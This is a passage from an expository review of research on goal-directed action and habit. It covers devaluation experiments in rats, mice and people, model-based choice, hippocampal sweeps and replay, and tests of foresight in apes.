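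Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls, even though they no longer wanted to eat the food. By the definition used here, pressing had become a habit for the rats with more training.

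The number of rewards is not the main factor in whether a habit forms. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that one procedure can create a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, whereas rats in another were still goal-directed after about 1,054. Dickinson suggested that habits develop when animals no longer experience a correlation between how often they press and how many rewards they get. If a lever delivers a reward for one press in three on average, a rat that speeds up from 30 to 60 presses a minute doubles its rewards from 10 to 20 a minute. If the lever rewards the first press after a random interval averaging 30 seconds, the same rat gets just under two rewards a minute at either speed. Consistent with Dickinson's suggestion, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* found that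 rats on the first kind of schedule were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

Bouton thinks habits form because animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. In one experiment, rats could earn a reward for pressing a lever only during a 30-second tone. Rats that could earn a reward during every tone formed a habit. Those that could earn one during only half of the tones remained goal-directed, even though both groups had the same number of rewarded presses. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box instead of a tone, rats formed a habit under both arrangements, and Bouton doesn't fully understand why.

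Failing a devaluation test doesn't always indicate a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight training sessions, sensitive after 16 and insensitive again after 31. The rats with little training also didn't distinguish clearly between the lever they knew and an unfamiliar one. They may have failed the test because they hadn't yet learned what the lever did, rather than because they had stopped caring about the outcome.

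### Separate circuits for goals and habits

If goal-directed actions and habits rely on different brain areas, damage to one area should disrupt goal-directed control and leave habits intact, while damage to another should do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence of separate brain areas than a single deficit, which could just mean that one ability is harder than the other.

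Rats show this pattern. Mannella and colleagues summarise the lesion experiments on goal-directed control. The evidence on habits includes work by Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) on the dorsolateral striatum, part of a deep brain structure that helps to select actions, and by Killcross and Coutureau (2003) on the infralimbic cortex. The infralimbic and prelimbic areas are parts of the rat's prefrontal cortex.

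| Damaged area | Effect on the devaluation test |
|---|---|
| Dorsomedial striatum | Rats become insensitive, whether the damage comes before or after training |
| Prelimbic cortex | Rats become insensitive only if the damage comes before training |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Rats stay sensitive after training that normally produces a habit |
| Infralimbic cortex | Rats stay sensitive after training that normally produces a habit |
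| Hippocampus | None, whether the damage comes before or after training |

Rats therefore seem to need the prelimbic cortex to learn which action leads to which outcome, but not to use that knowledge later. Updating what the outcome is worth involves other areas. If experimenters temporarily shut down the basolateral amygdala while a rat is filling up on a food, the rat later fails to favour the other lever, but if they shut it down afterwards, the rat chooses normally. The insular cortex seems to keep the new value available for the test. The current-worth chooser at the fork also kept information about which action leads to which outcome separate from information about what the outcome is worth.

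Mice can apparently keep this information even when it no longer affects their behaviour. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink while a frame held their heads still, so that future studies can follow single neurons as a habit forms. After the same initial training, one group practised for two more days and the other for seven. The lever paid at random intervals averaging 30 seconds. Before each ten-minute unrewarded test, a mouse filled up either on the flavour it had worked for or on the other one. The researchers summarised each mouse's behaviour with an index:

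$$\frac{\text{presses when devalued}}{\text{presses when devalued}+\text{presses when valued}}$$

A mouse that pressed 20 times when its flavour was devalued and 60 times when it wasn't would score 0.25, and a mouse that ignored devaluation would score 0.5. Among 27 mice, those with two days of practice pressed much less for the devalued flavour, but those with seven days showed no significant difference.

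The mice also took an omission test, a severe form of contingency degradation. The drink came every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. A mouse that never pressed could have collected 180 drinks in an hour. The mice with more practice pressed more and so received fewer drinks.

In a further experiment with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues used a drug and engineered receptors to suppress activity in the dorsolateral striatum during the tests. Mice with seven days of practice became sensitive to devaluation again and pressed less in the omission test. Because the researchers suppressed the area only after training, the mice must already have known what the lever produced. Bouton similarly finds that a surprising reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again. So an animal that acts out of habit may still have an internal model that would let it do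 better.

### Why habits are hard to produce in people

Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, scanned 59 people while they played a casino game. Each of eight shapes had a correct lever, left or right. Pulling it produced a chip with a picture of a house or a face, and the casino exchanged these chips for play money. In some blocks, one kind of chip was counterfeit and worthless. Each pull cost five dollars, and players who expected a counterfeit chip could get that money back only by pulling the lever that was normally wrong. The game hid their winnings during these blocks, for the same reason that rats get no food in the choice test.

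The 57 people in this part of the analysis pulled the old lever for a worthless chip on 10.17% of trials. They also chose the wrong lever on 6.79% of trials when the chip was still good, so not all of these slips came from habit. The difference of 3.4 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of devaluation. Correct responses took longer when the chip was worthless (498 milliseconds against 452), which may reflect the effort of suppressing the practised response.

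Before the chip appeared, activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex differed depending on whether a house or a face was coming. In a tiny part of this area, people with more distinct patterns were better at avoiding worthless chips. Stein and colleagues call this link preliminary. They found no sign that expecting a chip recreated the brain's response to seeing it. People may be able to anticipate an outcome well enough to choose without picturing it, though a negative result from one scanning study is weak evidence for this.

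It has been much harder to show that practice turns people's actions into habits. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, for either one day or three, then had them eat one snack until they were sick of it. The three-day group was less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits through overtraining, two of which used Tricomi's task. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks, after either 6 or 99 training trials. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, so one of the pedals no longer served a purpose. Students with more training were no more likely to keep pressing it.

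Two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of extra training. They think the task creates habits so quickly that many people already have them after one day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, reply that many of these people probably still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat what they earned during the test and could have been saving it for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed both teams' data and found that habit-like pressing was more common among people for whom devaluation had been less effective. They also ran a version with 107 people in which the devalued outcome cost money. Training for three days instead of one again made no difference, and most people stopped responding for the devalued outcome.

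This is the more plausible explanation. If one day of training could create a habit, three days should strengthen it, and a good test should detect the difference. The dispute also shows that an experimenter who misjudges what someone wants can mistake a goal-directed action for a habit.

People may still form habits that they can usually override. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people made a practised response when they had to answer very quickly, but responded according to their goal when they had more time. Newer methods have had some success with training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone app and found that people became less sensitive to devaluation with longer training. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses within about an hour, but had to exclude about half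 the participants in one experiment and 30% in another. Contingency tests haven't solved the problem. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that their test missed habits too.

### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields only a few minutes of useful data. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) devised a task that can use hundreds of choices to distinguish reliance on stored values (*model-free*) from forward search (*model-based*).

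The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, which pay money with probabilities that drift slowly. Suppose a player chooses A, unexpectedly lands on Y and wins. A player who relies on stored values will tend to choose A again, because A was followed by a win, while one who searches forward will tend to switch to B, because B leads to Y more often.

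| What just happened | Stored values favour | Forward search favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeating | Repeating |
| Usual screen, no win | Switching | Switching |
| Rare screen, win | Repeating | Switching |
| Rare screen, no win | Switching | Repeating |

People's choices fell between the two patterns. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but this also depended on whether the screen was the usual one. Daw and colleagues described these choices with a weighted average:

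$$Q=w\,Q_{\text{search}}+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{stored}}$$

For example, suppose everything was worth 0.5 before the surprising win, which raised the value of Y to 0.6 and the stored value of A to 0.55. The stored value of B is still 0.5. Forward search then gives A a value of $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.6=0.53$ and B a value of 0.57. With $w=0.5$, the averages of the forward-search and stored values are 0.54 for A and 0.535 for B, so the player is almost indifferent.

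A mixed pattern is evidence that people use more than the simple stored values of A and B, but it doesn't show that two brain systems both contribute to every choice, because the same person might search on some trials and not on others. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*, showed that players who use only a model can produce a mixed pattern if their model of the game is wrong. When the researchers explained the game more clearly, people's choices became mostly model-based.

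The opposite mistake is also possible, because a player can look model-based without searching, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. The player could learn rules such as "if Y has led to reward recently, choose B", and follow them like any other habit. This worry is more serious for animals that have had thousands of trials to discover such rules than for people who have just read the instructions. A successor representation would also produce much of the model-based pattern, because the rewards at X and Y change but the routes to them don't.

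It is also uncertain whether the two-step task and devaluation measure the same thing. An exploratory analysis in the phone-app study linked model-free learning to staying goal-directed after devaluation, but linked model-based learning to neither goal-directed behaviour nor habits. If that result holds up, researchers can't use model-based scores to measure how goal-directed someone is in general.

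### What a rat needs in order to choose

The rats at the two levers select actions in the sense used here. They prefer the lever whose food they value more at the time, and filling up on the other food would have reversed their preference. Selecting actions for a goal therefore doesn't require language or any other mental ability that only humans have.

Liljeholm argues that theories of goal-directed choice still leave out part of agency, which is how much difference an agent's options make. Suppose one box has a lever that gives food with probability 0.7 and another that gives water with probability 0.7. In a second box, both levers give food with probability 0.7. To a rat that is equally hungry and thirsty, all four levers have the same value. But once it has eaten, only the first box lets it choose water. Liljeholm measures this with *instrumental divergence*, which compares the outcome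 probabilities of two actions, $T_1$ and $T_2$, with their average, $T^*$:

$$\frac12\sum_o T_1(o)\log_2\frac{T_1(o)}{T^*(o)}+\frac12\sum_o T_2(o)\log_2\frac{T_2(o)}{T^*(o)}$$

The first box has a divergence of 0.7 and the second has a divergence of 0. In an experiment by Norton and Liljeholm, people choosing where to gamble behaved as if divergence were a reward in addition to the money. A devaluation test needs some divergence, because a rat in the second box would have no better lever to switch to.

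Rats may also know less about their goals than their choices suggest. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats received an illness-inducing injection straight after the sugar session, and the others received it six hours later. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. A follow-up experiment made all the rats ill straight away and let half of them taste the sugar again before the test. Those rats did cut back on the first action.

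Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions further from the reward depend on a value that the rat has to learn by tasting the outcome. Actions close to the reward can change without this tasting, because the rat reacts more automatically to things associated with the food. This may explain why Robert Rescorla's rats pressed less without tasting the food again. They didn't have to push open a panel to reach it, so pressing was closer to the reward.

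Hunger works in a similar way. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study by Balleine, who trained rats to press for a new food when they weren't hungry. Making them hungry later didn't increase their pressing unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. The rats seem to have relied on a value learned from experience. If they could vividly imagine eating the food, we might expect them to have realised that it would now be worth more.

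The lesion results also suggest that the choice test doesn't require episodic simulation. In people, the hippocampus is important for remembering particular events and imagining future ones in detail, but rats with hippocampal damage still respond normally to devaluation. Rats might still imagine outcomes in other situations, and recordings of hippocampal activity at choice points are a better way to investigate that.

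These experiments also don't test goal maintenance. The levers are in front of the rat throughout the choice test, and the rat is already hungry or full, so it can check what it wants each time it presses, as the current-worth chooser can.

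## Brain recordings of animals choosing

A rat choosing between two levers that deliver different foods has to press one of them, even if it wants both. So besides any predictions it makes, its brain needs a way to select one of several possible actions. Much simpler animals can do this too, and the mechanism need not involve predicting outcomes.

### Competition between options

The worm *C. elegans* navigates mainly by moving forwards or turning. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (Bennett, 2021) explains that food smells excite neurons that drive forward movement, while copper, harmful heat and the smell of predators excite neurons that drive turning. The two groups of neurons generally inhibit each other. Whether a worm crosses a strip of copper to reach food depends on how strong the food smell is compared with the copper.

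A small calculation shows why mutual inhibition produces a clear winner. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activity of two groups of neurons, one for each action. Each group receives an input ($I_A$ or $I_B$) and loses $w$ times the other group's activity, but activity can't fall below zero:

$$a=\max(0,\;I_A-w\,b)\qquad b=\max(0,\;I_B-w\,a)$$

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.8. If $w$ is 0.5, the groups settle at 0.8 and 0.4, so a 25% advantage in input becomes a twofold advantage in activity. If $w$ is 0.8, the weaker group falls silent. Neuroscientists call this a *winner-take-all* circuit.

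Mysore and Kothari (2020), in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, review research on competition between options in many animals, including zebrafish that swim left or right and molluscs that feed or escape. They point out that options have to be compared with each other rather than with a fixed cut-off, because an option worth 0.5 should beat one worth 0.4 but lose to one worth 0.8. Inhibition that depends on the strength of the rival provides this comparison. In another family of models, evidence for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold, which also explains how long a choice takes. Mysore and Kothari regard the two kinds of model as largely equivalent, but say researchers still know little about how real neurons implement either.

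The worm's choices also depend on what it needs. According to Bennett, food smells that attract a hungry worm often have no effect on a well-fed one. But chemicals that signal hunger act directly on many of the worm's sensory neurons, so hunger can change its response to a smell without the worm predicting that moving forwards will bring food. The worm could therefore pass a simple version of the fork test using inherited wiring.

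### How the basal ganglia release one action

In vertebrates, much of the competition between actions takes place in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. They include the striatum, where damage can abolish either goal-directed control or habits, depending on the part. The standard account of how they select an action has four steps:

1. The cortex and other areas send the striatum signals for several possible actions at once.
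2. Meanwhile, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the brain's movement centres, which holds all of these actions back.
3. When the signal for one action is strong enough, neurons in the striatum inhibit the output neurons that were holding that action back.
4. The movement centre for that action becomes active, while other pathways through the basal ganglia keep its competitors suppressed.

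Some of the best evidence that this arrangement is ancient comes from lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from those of mammals around 500 million years ago. In *Evolutionary conservation of the basal ganglia as a common vertebrate mechanism for action selection* (2011), Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported that lamprey basal ganglia have the same main components as those of mammals, with similar connections. These include output neurons that fire constantly and inhibit movement centres. The two lineages are much more likely to have inherited this circuit from a common ancestor than to have each evolved all of it separately.

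This evidence is mostly about wiring, and animals with the same wiring may not use it the same way. Bennett notes that birds and bats both inherited front legs from a common ancestor, but each lineage turned them into wings independently. Still, lampreys seem to have had the machinery for holding back several actions and releasing one long before human brains existed.

The basal ganglia could do this job for either of the value-based choosers at the fork. The signals they receive might reflect how often an action has led to a reward, or a prediction of what it would lead to now. To find out whether animals make such predictions while choosing, researchers have mostly studied rats at maze junctions.

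### Looking both ways

Rats at a junction sometimes stop and turn their heads from one path to the other before they move on. Yerkes described this behaviour in 1907, and Muenzinger later named it *vicarious trial and error*, or VTE, as if the rat were trying out the paths without walking down them. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) recounts a finding by Edward Tolman, a psychologist who argued that rats learn maps of their surroundings. His rats looked back and forth more often as they learned to tell a black curtain from a white one, then less often once they had mastered the task.

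Researchers now often measure VTE by adding up every change in the direction of the head's movement. If the head swings 40 degrees to the left and then 80 degrees to the right, the total is 120 degrees, even though the head ends up only 40 degrees from where it started. VTE fades as a task becomes routine and returns when the task changes. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* (Stout, Hallock and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Steiner and Redish in which VTE reappeared when the food moved to the other arm of a maze.

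People do something similar. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* (Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues, 2021), people moved around a virtual track where they could wait for short videos or sweets, or skip them. When the wait was close to the longest a person would usually accept, they took longer to decide and were more likely to pause or turn back and forth.

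These findings fit the idea that VTE is a sign of deliberation, but we would also expect them if animals look around more when they are unsure. In Bett and colleagues' maze, rats showed more VTE on trials where they made a mistake than on the trials just before or after. We can't tell from head movements whether a rat is considering where each path leads or just looking for a clue.

### Decoding a position from place cells

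The hippocampus offers a more direct way to find out, because it contains *place cells*, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. One place cell might fire near the start of a maze and another halfway down the left arm. After recording many of these cells while a rat explores, researchers can infer a location from which cells are firing.

Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, explains how to do this with Bayes' rule. If $x$ is a location and $s_i$ is what cell $i$ does during a short period, then

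$$P(x\mid s)\;\propto\;P(x)\prod_i P(s_i\mid x)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", and the formula assumes that at a given location the cells fire independently. Suppose the only two places are the left arm and the right arm, and both are equally likely beforehand. Cell 1 fires with probability 0.5 in the left arm and 0.1 in the right, and cell 2 fires with probability 0.1 in the left arm and 0.5 in the right. If cell 1 fires and cell 2 doesn't, the left arm gets $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ and the right arm gets $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. The decoder divides each value by their sum, 0.5, which gives the left arm a probability of 90%.

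This answer is easy to check when the rat is in the left arm. If the rat is at the junction, the answer might be an error, or the cells might be representing a place where the rat isn't. Johnson suggests checking whether the pattern of activity is coherent, meaning that cells for neighbouring parts of the left arm fire together while the rest stay quiet. If the active cells belong to places scattered all over the maze, the pattern is probably noise. This test can show that the activity represents the left arm, but not that the rat is considering going there.

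### Sweeps down one arm and then the other

Adam Johnson and David Redish used this kind of decoding in an influential 2007 study. Some of their rats ran through a series of four T-shaped junctions to reach food, and others faced a single junction where a tone indicated the correct side. When rats paused at the junction where a mistake would have the worst consequences, the decoded position moved ahead of them down one arm and then down the other. These *sweeps* tended to occur during VTE, and Johnson reports that they depended on the task and on the rat's experience.

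This looks a lot like forward search, but later work showed that similar activity also occurs without a pause. While a rat is moving, electrical activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (Drieu and Zugaro, 2019) describes how, within each cycle, place cells fire in the order of the places along the rat's path. The sequence is a much faster version of the journey and extends ahead of the rat.

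In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (2020), Kay, Chung and colleagues studied these cycles in a maze whose central path split into two arms. Rats had to remember which arm they had visited last and choose the other. In 1,756 cells from 12 rats, activity could alternate between representing the left arm in one cycle and the right arm in the next. Each cycle lasted about 125 milliseconds, in which a rat running at 50 centimetres a second covers about 6 centimetres. Activity representing the current location could come at any point in a cycle, but activity representing the arm the rat didn't choose was concentrated in the second half.

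If every cycle were left or right at random, one in eight runs of four cycles would still alternate perfectly. Kay and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times and found that alternation was more common in the real data than chance could easily explain. They also tested 141 periods of alternation individually, and 93 were unlikely to be due to chance. Cells were more likely to skip every other cycle when the rat was approaching the fork than after it had passed. Nautilus' *In Brain Waves Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures* reports that the researchers had expected the two sets of cells to fire together sometimes near the fork, but the cells never did.

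The alternation often occurred while rats were running fast without turning their heads, so animals may go through possibilities much more often than VTE suggests. However, the decoded arm did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take. This doesn't rule out deliberation, because a rat comparing two arms would have to represent both. But we would expect the same result if the activity had nothing to do with the choice.

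If the hippocampus only supplies possibilities, something else must evaluate them, and one candidate is the prefrontal cortex. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from both areas in nine rats on a similar maze. Fast sequences in the hippocampus covered both alternatives, while those in the prefrontal cortex predicted the coming choice. Another candidate is the ventral striatum, where some neurons that fire when a rat receives food also fire at the choice point, before any food arrives. This activity could reflect the value of an arm the rat has not yet entered.

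### Damage to the hippocampus and its connections

If VTE depends on sweeps, damaging the hippocampus should disrupt VTE. Bett and colleagues tested this with a maze that had four goal boxes, only one of which held food the rats could reach. After a rat found the food, it had nine more trials with the food in the same place, and then the food moved to another box. The researchers injected a toxin into the hippocampus of six rats, destroying about 82% of the cells in its upper part and 38% in its lower part. Five other rats had sham surgery, in which surgeons opened the skull without injecting the toxin.

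The rats with hippocampal damage made more mistakes than the rats with sham surgery, both before and after finding the food, but showed about as much VTE overall. The sham-surgery rats looked back and forth more before finding the food than afterwards, while the damaged rats showed no significant difference between the two periods. This suggests that the hippocampus helps rats deliberate when they don't know where the food is. The evidence is weak, though, because a significant difference in one small group and not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

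The same rats then learned to choose between a black curtain and a white one, with the food always behind the same colour.

| Task | Effect on accuracy | Effect on VTE |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the box with food | Damaged rats made more errors | Similar amount overall, but no clear rise before they found the food |
| Choosing the right curtain | None detected | None detected |

In the curtain task, both groups looked back and forth a lot at first and much less by the eighth session. When the researchers added a grey curtain that never led to food, VTE increased again and accuracy fell. So rats can show VTE with most of the upper hippocampus gone, and a pause at a choice point doesn't prove that sweeps are occurring. The two tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the rats had practised the maze before surgery but not the curtain task, and the maze had gaps they had to jump.

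Stout and colleagues temporarily silenced the nucleus reuniens, a small part of the thalamus that forms one of the main routes between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. They did this in nine rats that had learned to alternate between the arms of a T-shaped maze, with a 30-second wait between trials. The rats showed VTE about as often as before, but when they did, they were more likely to choose the wrong arm. Some kept returning to an arm where they had just found no food, looking back and forth before repeating the mistake. During VTE, the theta rhythms in the two areas were also less closely matched, and prefrontal activity predicted hippocampal activity less well.

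In *Skipping ahead*, Robinson and Brandon (2021) propose that the nucleus reuniens is part of a circuit that keeps possible futures separate by assigning them to alternate theta cycles. Stout and colleagues' results fit this proposal, but they also have a simpler explanation. A rat needs to remember its last choice to know which arm to visit next. If it forgets, it may look both ways and choose badly even if its sweeps are normal.

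### Replay of past goals

Place cells also produce rapid sequences when a rat is resting or eating. These *replays* occur during short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples, when the theta rhythm is absent. A replay can represent a path the rat took earlier or one it is about to take, so many researchers have suggested that animals use replay to plan.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*. Four rats searched a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. Once a rat found that arm, the reward stayed there until the rat had collected it between 4 and 15 times, then moved without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time for replay.

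The replays had little to do with the next choice. While rats were searching, about 20% of their replays of distant places before a choice represented the arm that had given a reward in the previous round, compared with 12.5% if all eight arms were equally likely. Replays of the arm that the rat was about to enter were only slightly more common than chance, and not in every rat. Such replays happened less than once per trial on average and were no less common before mistakes. When the researchers used the replays to predict whether a rat would choose correctly, their predictions were little or no better than chance.

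Rats were no less likely to go to the old arm after replaying it, which suggests the replays weren't reminders to avoid it. They mostly stopped visiting the old arm within a few trials of its last reward, but replays of it peaked several trials after that reward and stayed common for at least two more rounds. Rats also replayed arms they hadn't visited recently more than those they had just left. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps store and maintain memories of important places and doesn't directly guide the next choice.

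They also suggest why replay did predict the rat's path in earlier studies. In those studies, rats usually travelled to familiar places that had often rewarded them, so replay of a past success and replay of a plan would look the same. In their own task, replay of the current goal became consistently more common only after a rat had received at least five rewards there.

However, replay might help an animal choose even if it doesn't predict the next choice. In Russek and colleagues' simulations, an agent that replayed remembered steps between choices could adapt to changes that an agent with a basic successor representation could not. If rats do something similar, they could replay an old goal and use the updated information much later. Gillespie and colleagues' rats also knew the task very well and had only one arm to choose each time, so they may have had little need to plan.

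Other recordings do predict where an animal will go. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, found that activity in the five seconds before a rat entered an arena predicted its destination and path. But a signal that predicts a destination may represent only the route, and not what the animal expects to find at the end. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports that activity at the start of a maze depended on the route the rat was about to take, and differed even between two routes to the same goal. In mice searching for water and returning home, Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, also found activity that distinguished overlapping routes.

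### Sweeps that occur whatever the goal

*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025) raised a more basic doubt about whether sweeps at a fork represent options. Vollan and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex as rats moved around. In each theta cycle, the decoded position swept outwards from the rat, alternating between the left and right of its path from one cycle to the next. This happened in open spaces with no fork, whatever the rat was trying to reach. The sweeps also extended to places the rats had never visited and couldn't get to, and they continued during dreaming sleep.

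The alternation that Kay and colleagues saw may therefore be an instance of a general left–right scan. At a fork, such a scan would land on each arm in turn even if the rat had already made up its mind, so the alternation wouldn't show that the rat was choosing between them. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* had already suggested that the hippocampus generates possibilities in general, and doesn't just project the animal's experience into the past or future.

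But a scan that doesn't depend on the goal could still help an animal pursue one. In generate-and-test terms, it would supply the candidates, and other areas, such as the prefrontal cortex or ventral striatum, would test them. When people think of dinners, by contrast, what they generally like affects which options come to mind. If the scan does work independently of the goal, the sweeps should stay much the same when an outcome loses its value, while activity in the areas that evaluate them should change.

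### Changing the activity itself

To find out whether sweeps or replays influence a choice, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the choice changes. In 2012, Jadhav and colleagues interrupted sharp-wave ripples in awake rats learning a maze, and the rats became worse at choosing an arm based on where they had just been. So the ripples matter for behaviour, but interrupting them removed replays of every kind, and the rats could have done worse because they had lost either a plan or a memory.

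In 2020, Michael Häusser's group used light to activate small numbers of place cells that represented particular locations in mice running through a virtual corridor. This was enough to bias the animals' behaviour, which shows that place-cell activity can affect what an animal does. But the stimulation may have worked by changing the mice's sense of where they were, rather than by presenting them with a possible future.

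In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (2025), Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues decoded the activity of rats' place cells in real time and delivered food when it represented a target location elsewhere in the maze. The rats learned to produce this activity more often without going to that location. Activity representing distant places can therefore depend on reward, even if much of it normally follows a fixed rhythm.

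Researchers could use the same technology to test whether sweeps help rats choose. A computer could detect sweeps towards the left arm and interrupt only those. If rats use sweeps to compare the arms, this should impair their choices most when the left arm leads to something newly valuable, and have little effect once the route has become a habit.

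## Tests of foresight in other animals and young children

People can act on a need they don't have yet, as when someone packs a coat on a warm morning because the evening will be cold. Researchers disagree about whether any other animal can do this. A rat at a fork in a maze doesn't have to, because it is choosing for the next few seconds, to satisfy a hunger it already feels.

### Where the human difference might lie

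Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, argue that there is no convincing evidence of *mental time travel* in any animal except humans. By this they mean reliving particular past events and imagining particular future ones. Imagining future events in this way is episodic simulation. They contrast mental time travel with two simpler ways of being ready for the future. An animal can respond to a cue that has usually come before food, or it can know a general fact, as people know that the sun will set tonight without picturing the sunset.

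Nobody can observe what an animal imagines, so Suddendorf and Corballis look for cases where an animal voluntarily solves a problem it doesn't have yet, in a way that chance, instinct and simpler learning can't explain. This test is stricter than asking whether an animal remembers what happened, where and when. But it doesn't resolve the doubt in *The Ape That Lived to Tell the Tale* about whether any behaviour can show that an animal has the experience that goes with mental time travel in people.

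They compare mental time travel to putting on a play, which takes many kinds of work besides acting. Their view of the animal evidence in 2007 was roughly this:

| Part of the production | Mental ability | Evidence in other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Holding an imagined scene in mind alongside the real one | Some in great apes |
| Playwright | Recombining remembered elements, and nesting one idea inside another | Little or none for nesting |
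| Actors | Representing oneself and other individuals | Limited, mainly in great apes |
| Set | Understanding physical causes and time | Partial and disputed |
| Director | Judging and revising imagined scenes | Very limited |
| Executive producer | Suppressing present urges and managing many goals | Nothing comparable |
| Broadcaster | Telling others about the scene | None |

Nesting lets someone plan a surprise party, which involves imagining a guest who is imagining a quiet evening. Suddendorf and Corballis think a weakness in any one component could prevent useful foresight. If so, an animal that fails a test might lack only one component.

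Suddendorf and Corballis have since come to disagree. In *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel*, Corballis cites studies of apes, rats, ravens, jays and even cuttlefish, and argues that mental time travel may have begun far back in evolution. Suddendorf still defended human uniqueness in an interview with Bhattacharya (2023), *The human mind is a virtual time machine*.

Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, classifies agents by how they make decisions. The first vertebrates were goal-directed agents, which could only decide whether to go ahead with an action. The first mammals became intentional agents by adding an "executive tier", which let them simulate several actions and their likely results, choose one and hold back the others. Lizards are a living example of the first type, and squirrels of the second.

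Great apes added a further tier that monitors the executive tier, so they can reconsider a decision when new information arrives. Tomasello calls this rational agency in *The Evolution of Agency*. The idea has some experimental support. O'Madagain (2022) reports that when apes saw evidence against their belief about which of two rewards was larger, they stopped to look for more information before choosing. Humans then added shared agency, first by pursuing joint goals with a partner and later by following group norms.

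Tomasello thinks children go through a similar series. If someone hides a toy under a single cloth, an eight-month-old quickly pulls the cloth off. With two cloths, infants of that age often search under the one where they last found the toy, even though they have just watched it go under the other. They get this right at about 11 months. Tomasello infers that younger infants don't compare the two options and just go for whatever attracts them. But an infant could also compare both places and still be unable to stop a practised reach.

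Tomasello's distinction matters for animal experiments too, because an animal that reliably takes the better of two things may not have compared them. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since a squirrel could simulate where its next jump will take it without being able to imagine what will happen tomorrow.

### Saving tools for later

The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the idea of episodic memory, proposed a test of foresight based on an Estonian children's story. In the story, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon, and the next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the "spoon test" if it takes something now that will be useful later, in another place.

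Suddendorf and Corballis describe a version that Mulcahy and Call tried with bonobos and orangutans in 2006. The apes first learned to use a tool to get grapes from an apparatus. Mulcahy and Call then blocked the apparatus and offered eight tools, two of which would work. The apes could carry tools into a waiting room and return to the apparatus an hour later. On average they came back with a suitable tool on 7 of 16 trials, and one orangutan did so on 15. An ape that took one tool at random and always brought it back would have succeeded on about 4. The most successful orangutan and the best bonobo also beat chance when they had to wait overnight.

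The right tools never changed, though, so the apes could have relied on stored values. If each rewarded use moves a tool's value a tenth of the way from its current level towards 1, a tool that starts at 0 and works 30 times ends up with a value of $1-0.9^{30}\approx0.96$. An ape offered this tool and six useless ones would take it without needing to think about the apparatus, because the tool itself had become attractive, much as a lever might to a rat.

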